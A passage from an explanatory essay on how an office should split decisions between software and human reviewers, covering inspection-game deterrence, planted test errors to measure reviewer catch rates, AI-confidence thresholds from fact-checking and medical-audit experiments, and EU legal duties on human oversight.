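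The commitment has to be something the manager can't easily drop, such as a legal minimum or a published lottery whose odds outsiders can verify. The office should announce the share of claims it will review but not which ones. It should also make its reviews last the whole budget period. In the longer version of von Stengel's game, the inspector has a fixed number of inspections to spread over several periods, and the other side can count them. Once the inspections are used up, the other side cheats in every remaining period when it has something to gain. An office that used up its monthly review budget by the 20th could expect similar cheating for the rest of the month.

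### Is full automation ever the safest choice?

Deterrence in these models relies on catching and punishing lies. Iakovlev (2026), in *Adversarial Elicitation*, finds that human decision-makers can be useful even when neither is possible. An informed party, such as an insurance applicant, sends a message that costs nothing. An algorithm decides a share χ of cases by a rule fixed in advance, and a person decides the rest after working out what each message reveals. Several patterns of behaviour may be stable under the same rule, and Iakovlev judges each rule by the worst of them.

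With full automation, the algorithm has to make every message equally attractive, because otherwise all applicants would send the most attractive one. But applicants who are indifferent between messages have no reason to tell the truth and may pick one at random. The insurer is then guaranteed no more than it would get without messages.

A person who interprets the messages can rule this out. In the simplest example, applicants are of a high or a low type, and the algorithm decides half the cases. It gives the worst outcome to anyone who reports "low" and the best to anyone who reports "high". Applicants will use both messages only if the person does the opposite. That makes sense only if every "low" report comes from a high type and every "high" report from a low type, in which case the reports fully reveal the applicants' types.

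As the algorithm decides a larger share of cases, a smaller difference between its responses is enough to balance the difference between the person's. When it decides 99% of cases, the difference required is about 1% of what it was at 50%. Full automation is therefore never optimal by this worst-case standard, but the insurer can make the human share as small as it likes.

The result depends on strong assumptions:

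- Applicants care only about the decision, whatever the truth is, and can say anything at no cost.
- They don't all send the same message. No mix of people and software in the model can prevent that outcome, so Iakovlev excludes it.
- The person correctly infers what each message means and acts on it. A tired reviewer who accepts whatever the software says would provide no discipline.
- The insurer cares about the worst case. In a numerical example, its payoff is 0.21 without communication, 0.23 under the best guarantee and 0.27 under full automation if applicants tell the truth. An insurer that trusted them to do so would automate everything.

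The person in this model also decides cases from scratch instead of checking the software's decisions, and the model leaves out the cost of that person. It supports keeping some human decisions, but it can't help the benefits office choose between 0.1% and 12.5%.

### When the office should still review nothing

Sampling is unnecessary if errors can easily be found in some other way. A firm whose software sorts parcels learns of many mistakes when the parcels come back. Appeals are less reliable, because households that get too little may complain, but few report that they got too much.

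Deterrence is irrelevant if nobody can respond to the share of cases reviewed, for instance when software files documents that the office itself has scanned. Review may also be unnecessary as a deterrent if an automatic match with employers' payroll records already exposes false income statements.

Sampling can also cost more than it saves if the office will make too few decisions. If it expected to make only 1,000 decisions before its next software change, even perfect knowledge of the error rate would save it only about $230, enough to pay for 115 checks. The office would learn too little about the error rate from that many checks to justify the wages.

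## How should people and machines divide the work in the light of these models?

An office that can tell risky claims from safe ones should let the software settle the safe ones and have people check the claims where a check saves more than it costs. It should also have people check a small random sample of the rest. The calculation then determines the share of claims reviewed, so the manager doesn't need to pick it in advance.

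### An order of work

1. **Measure the inputs.** A random audit gives the machine error rate, p, and timing the checks gives their cost, c. Planted errors give the catch rate, d, and the false-correction rate, f. The error loss, L, is partly a judgment, so the manager should write down what it includes and work with a range.
2. **Rank the claims by expected saving**, not just by the chance of an error.
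3. **Plot the saving from each further block of reviews.** The manager should use audited results for this, because the software's own risk scores may be wrong.
4. **Set the threshold** where the next check would save nothing. If the reviewers run out of time before that point, the plot shows what another reviewer would be worth.
5. **Add a random sample** of the claims below the threshold, to notice changes in the software and, where people could cheat, to deter them.
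6. **Check the staffing.** If the planned load would tire reviewers or create a queue, the catch rate and the cost of a check are different from the values in step 1, and the manager has to redo the plot.
7. **Recompute** when any input changes.

The order matters mainly because of step 6. A manager who starts from the number of reviewers already on the payroll will find work for all of them and won't learn whether the last ten save any money.

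For the benefits office with its three kinds of claim and a 3% average error rate, the plan looks like this.

| Part of the plan | Checks a day | Effect on daily cost |
|---|---|---|
| All complex claims | 500 | −$9,840 |
| All moderate claims | 2,500 | −$2,625 |
| A random 1% of simple claims | 70 | +$182 |
| Planted errors | 20 | +$40 |

The plan saves about $12,240 a day compared with no review. The checks take about 155 hours, which would keep 19 reviewers busy all day, so the office needs a few more than that to avoid a backlog. Full review would need 63 reviewers.

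Moderate claims take about four-fifths of the reviewers' time but bring only about a fifth of the saving. Reviewing them is also the part of the plan most likely to be a mistake. Checking a complex claim saves money even if reviewers catch only 10% of errors, but checking a moderate one saves money only if they catch at least 59%. Checking moderate claims also stops saving money if the false-correction rate is above 2.1%, instead of the assumed 1%. Most of the effort in step 1 should therefore go into measuring how well reviewers perform on moderate claims.

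### Measuring the catch rate

How often reviewers change the software's decision is a poor measure of how well review works, because two offices can have almost the same rate of changes and very different reviewers. Many managers will be tempted to use it anyway, since it is the easiest figure to collect.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Machine error rate | 4% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 80% | 40% |
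| False-correction rate | 1% | 1% |
| Decisions that reviewers change | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| Decisions still wrong after review | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An office where reviewers change nothing might have perfect software, or reviewers who approve whatever they see.

To tell these cases apart, the manager needs some claims whose right answer is already known. Airport security has long done this with software called threat image projection. It adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, records whether the screener reports it, and then tells the screener the item was artificial.

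The benefits office could estimate how often reviewers catch the software's errors by adding test cases to their queue. These would be old claims that a supervisor has settled, each given the kind of wrong decision that the software sometimes makes. With 400 planted errors and a catch rate near 80%, the estimate would have a standard error of 2 percentage points. At 20 planted errors a day, the test would take 20 working days and cost $800 in reviewers' time, plus the supervisor's time to prepare the claims.

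The alternative is to have a second person recheck claims that have already been reviewed. That person would have to recheck about 8,000 moderate claims to come across 400 real errors, which would cost at least $16,000. They would probably also miss some of the errors that the first reviewer missed.

A similar test, using decisions known to be right, would measure the rate of false corrections. With about 1,000 such decisions, an estimated rate of 1% would have a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from the 2.1% at which checking moderate claims stops being worthwhile. This test is easy to prepare because it can use ordinary past claims.

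The office can plant only the errors it has thought of. A misread pay slip is easy to imitate, but a partner the claimant never mentioned leaves no trace in the file. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The random audit helps because it shows which errors the software makes.

Planting many errors can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure, if reviewers pay more attention when they come across errors more often. Twenty a day among 3,070 real checks is probably too few to matter. An office that plants far more, for instance to give reviewers an incentive, has to keep planting that many for the measured rate to hold.

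### Which cases should go to people?

The clearest test of dividing cases by the machine's confidence is the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues. Participants judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and they could look things up. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning a $20 prize. GPT-4o, a leading AI model in 2024, had no internet access and estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers adjusted its estimates to match the share of statements that were true.

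In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's estimate. When the estimate was 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When the AI was confident, they would have done better by following it. People beat the AI only when its estimate was between 33% and 69%.

The participants were overconfident. When they said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the participants' lost accuracy to this overconfidence in their own research, and very little to distrust of the AI.

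The second stage used different participants, who made 80,000 judgements in all. Each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies.

| Who decides | What people see of the AI's estimate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide every statement | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People decide every statement | The estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide every statement | One of three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI decides every statement | – | 73.3% |
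| The AI decides when confident, people when it is not | Nothing about the individual statement | 74.7% |
| The AI decides when confident, people when it is not | The estimate | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than giving them all to one or the other. With the statements divided, showing people the AI's estimate added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44), because the AI was uncertain about the statements left to them and its estimates carried little information. The estimate was much more useful when people had to decide everything, because they then also saw it for cases where the AI was confident. Showing the estimate as one of three levels worked as well as showing an exact figure, so an organisation that keeps people in charge of every decision doesn't need an elaborate display.

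A caseworker might still want to see the software's output. The participants saw only a probability, but software that flags a suspicious income entry could save the caseworker several minutes of searching.

The experiment measured accuracy but not the cost of people's time. At the edges of the range from 33% to 69%, people are no better than the AI, so any cost narrows the range. If a judgement costs 2% of the loss from an error, as in the benefits office, the range shrinks to roughly 36% to 66%.

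Better software shrinks the human share much more. Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model with internet access, replaced GPT-4o and people performed as before. The share of statements that should go to people would fall from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain in accuracy over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The office would get one more right answer for about every 20 human judgements with the old model, and for about every 35 with the new one. At $2 each, 35 judgements cost $70, which is still less than a $100 error. But the $70 is an average, and most of the remaining statements are near the edges of the range, where people add almost nothing.

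These are predictions, since no new participants took part. Flaws in the answer key also matter at this level of accuracy. The researchers examined 20 of the newer model's supposed mistakes and judged that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels, so a gain of 0.4 points is too small to trust.

### Testing a threshold before using it

A threshold that looks best on past cases will often do worse on new ones, because part of its success was luck. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose that an organisation guard against this by choosing the cheapest review policy on one set of cases, freezing it, and then testing it on cases not used to choose it.

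They applied it to 16 AI systems that audited 750 patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and verdicts below a confidence threshold went to a clinician. They set a target of 76% correct final verdicts and looked for the policy that met it with the fewest reviews, without assigning a cost to errors.

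The researchers used half of the cases to choose thresholds and the other half to test them. A policy passed only if the test results made it statistically likely that its true success rate was at least the target. When the researchers chose thresholds that just met the target on the first half, 46% of policies passed across all the targets they tried. Aiming five percentage points higher required more reviews but raised the pass rate to 95%.

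Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on the first half of the cases (72.5% and 72.8%), but to meet the target, people had to review 29.6% of cases with Sonnet 5 and 39.2% with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5's confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An office choosing between two products should therefore compare how well each one's confidence identifies its mistakes, as well as how many mistakes it makes.

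Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the target only with review of every case, because its confidence scores were too coarse. It used just five different values. To see why this matters, suppose that 70% of a system's verdicts share the highest score, that 75% of those are right, and that clinicians get 90% of the reviewed cases right. Accepting the whole top group gives

0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 79.5%,

which falls short of the 81% that the policy has to reach on the first half of the cases. The only stricter threshold accepts nothing, so the review share jumps from 30% to 100%. The costs have nothing to do with this corner solution. If the organisation reviewed a random part of the tied group, a total share of 40% would be enough. A second signal that broke the ties would be better still, since reviewers would then see the worst of the tied cases first.

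The 90% success rate is an assumption, because no clinician reviewed anything in this study. Chatrath and colleagues report that the rate could fall to 67.7% for Sonnet 5, 80.5% for GPT-5.4 and 89% for GPT-5.6 Luna before each policy failed. The limit for Luna is only one percentage point below the assumed rate. An office can use such limits to decide how carefully to measure its reviewers' success rate.

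If clinicians were right only 80% of the time, review could do harm. Sonnet 5 was right 83.7% of the time on the half of cases where it was most confident, so sending those cases to a clinician would lower the overall success rate. Even with clinicians at the assumed 90%, no mixture of clinicians and software could reach a target above 90%, because none of the systems exceeded that rate even on its most confident cases. The share of cases needing review rises steeply as the target approaches 90%. At a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases.

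Setting a target can help a manager who cannot put a dollar value on hardship, but the target still implies one. Suppose the benefits office wants 98.5% of final decisions to be right. If reviewers check the riskiest claims first, this takes about 1,860 checks a day, and the last of them cost about $66 for each error they remove. A manager who is content with that target is acting as if a wrong decision does about $66 of damage. If the manager thinks the damage is greater, the target is too low.

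### How much the answer depends on the inputs

The best division of work can change a great deal when the cost of a person's time changes. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, show this with chest X-rays. They used the recorded opinions of 159 radiologists on 324 images. For each image, their method predicts how good the diagnosis would be from the AI alone, a radiologist alone, and a radiologist who sees the AI's opinion. It then picks the option with the best predicted result after subtracting the cost of the radiologist. If that cost changes, only the last step needs repeating.

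They score a diagnosis from 0 to 1 by how close the stated probability is to the right answer, and measure the radiologist's cost on the same scale. A cost of 0.02 is therefore 2% of the loss from a completely wrong answer, the same ratio as $2 to $100 in the benefits office. The table shows the results for airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs). The last column, calculated from the reported figures, shows what would have happened if the hospital had kept the policy it used when the radiologist's cost was zero.

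| Cost of a radiologist | Images that involve a radiologist | Score | Score minus cost | Score minus cost under the zero-cost policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.8% | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| 0.02 | 53.8% | 0.774 | 0.763 | 0.776 |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 0.720 | 0.716 | 0.748 |
| 0.10 | 0% | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.701 |

A benefits office with the same pattern of savings would review 54% of its claims if an error cost $100, 8% if it cost $40 and none if it cost $20. Few managers could say with confidence which of these error costs is right.

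Judging by the last column, the method seems to have withdrawn the radiologists too early. At a cost of 0.05, it involved them in 7.7% of images and scored 0.716 after costs, whereas involving them in nearly all images would have scored 0.748. The method acts on predicted savings, which seem to have been too low here. The test had only 65 images, and the radiologists were involved in five of them, so the difference could be partly due to chance. The result is still a good reason for an office to check its predicted savings against audited ones before it dismisses anybody.

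For the other finding, abnormalities in the heart and the middle of the chest, the share of images involving radiologists fell from 78.5% to 1.5% when the cost rose from zero to 0.02. The score was 0.768 both with radiologists involved in 78.5% of the images and with none, so their involvement at zero cost had not improved it. A manager who saw only the shares would wrongly think that the hospital had given up a lot of useful review, so the plot of savings in step 3 is more useful than any single percentage.

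An office can prepare for such changes by keeping its records in a reusable form. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes by how much work they cause. If only the cost of an error or of a check changes, the office can redo the arithmetic on the stored results. If it changes its definition of an error, it may be able to score the old cases again. If the software or the mix of claimants changes, it needs new cases. So after a software update, the benefits office should treat its old threshold as a guess until a new audit confirms it.

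### Legal duties as constraints

The cost calculation leaves out some reasons for review, including several legal requirements. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) broadly bans fully automated decisions with serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent, and where a law permits the decision and protects the people affected. Under the first two exceptions, the person affected must at least be able to get a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

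Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, but it doesn't set the share of decisions that people must review. High-risk systems generally include software that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

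In the model, a legal duty limits the policies that the manager can choose from. Which quantity it limits depends on the duty.

| Duty | What it does in the model |
|---|---|
| A person must decide every case | Fixes r at 1 |
| People must check a minimum share | Sets a floor under r |
| Anyone affected can ask for a person | Adds every claim whose claimant asks |
| Overseers must be competent and alert | Sets a floor under d, and usually raises c |

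Under the first duty, full review costs the benefits office $35,700 a day, compared with $17,535 for reviewing only the moderate and complex claims. It also leaves more wrong decisions, 157 a day compared with 115, because the office's reviewers introduce more errors into simple claims than they correct. A law that sets a minimum of 50% is milder, forcing the office to check 2,000 simple claims a day at a net cost of about $2.60 each. The law is worthwhile if what it protects, such as the claimant's standing as someone whose case a person has looked at, is worth at least that much. The cost doesn't seem absurd, although 2,000 hurried checks may not give anyone that standing.

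A right to request human review can be much cheaper, because claimants know things that the office doesn't. Suppose 200 of the day's 7,000 simple claimants ask for a review, and the decisions on 10 of their claims are wrong. That 5% error rate is ten times the average for simple claims and above the 3.70% break-even rate, so these reviews pay for themselves if they happen before the decisions take effect. Later reviews recover less. The right does nothing about overpayments, and people who are ill or struggle with forms may not use it, so an office that relied on it alone would correct mistakes mostly for its more confident claimants.

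Lawmakers could also limit the number of errors and let the office choose the review share, but the limit has to be achievable. If a law required 99% of the benefits office's decisions to be correct, no review share would satisfy it. The office's lowest possible error rate is 1.15%, which it gets by reviewing only the moderate and complex claims. To comply, it would have to improve the software or train its reviewers until they wrongly changed fewer than about 0.44% of correct decisions.

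### Can the overseers do what the law asks?

A minimum for r is easy to meet with reviewers who approve everything. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that this is what usually happens. He surveyed 41 documents, including 23 proposed or enacted laws, that require or recommend human oversight of algorithms used by governments. For instance, Canada requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses a high-risk system, and Washington State requires "meaningful human review" of some decisions that involve facial recognition.

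Green objects first that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them. He also objects that the policies do harm, because an agency can justify adopting a faulty algorithm by saying that a person is watching it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person. A reviewer in the benefits office with three minutes for each claim would be badly placed to take on that responsibility.

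The case for the mandates rests only partly on catching errors. Green himself explains that people want discretion in public services because an algorithm applies rules fixed in advance and can't adapt to a family whose circumstances their writers didn't foresee. People also tend to find automated decisions less fair, and may have no proper way to inspect or challenge them. A test with planted errors would miss most of this, because it counts a decision as right when it follows the rules. A caseworker who notices that the rules produce a cruel result in one case has done something valuable, but the model counts it as a false correction or doesn't count it at all.

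On accuracy, the experiments support Green's criticism of blanket review duties more than criticism of review in general. In the fact-checking experiment, people who decided every statement with the AI's help did slightly worse than the AI alone. Agarwal and colleagues predict a wider gap with the newer model, with 83.0% accuracy for people using the AI and 86.4% for the AI alone. But people clearly did better than the AI on the statements where it was most uncertain. A law that requires a person to review every decision uses most of that person's time where it helps least. The participants were members of the public checking trivia, and trained caseworkers with access to a claimant's records may well do better. An agency should have to demonstrate that, and Green complains that agencies rarely do have to.

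Article 14 of the AI Act requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that this duty falls on the company that provides the system, although the causes of the bias also include motivation and the way work is organised, which the organisation using the system controls. Article 26 separately requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary skills. In the benefits office, if the vendor put a warning on every screen and the manager set a quota of 160 claims a day, the quota would probably affect the catch rate more.

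Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that anyone could easily enforce the duty. To prove that an overseer relied too much on the machine, a court would need to know the right decision, and for many decisions nobody does. They suggest that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on the bias, and ask whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of awareness of it. Planted errors would help with proof, at least for decisions that have a definite right answer. A regulator could ask an office for its measured catch rate, and the office would struggle to justify a rate of 20%.

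Green would go further and require the agency to explain in writing, before it uses an algorithm, why one is suitable for the decision, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the case, and the agency could not use the algorithm without both the evidence and approval.

The alternative to the algorithm is usually a caseworker, who also makes mistakes. State auditors find payment errors in SNAP, where people make the decisions. If an agency had to prove what share of the algorithm's errors its reviewers catch, but never how often caseworkers err without the algorithm, it might keep a worse system because nobody had measured that system's errors. The fairer test is to plant the same errors, and audit the same random sample of claims, under both arrangements.
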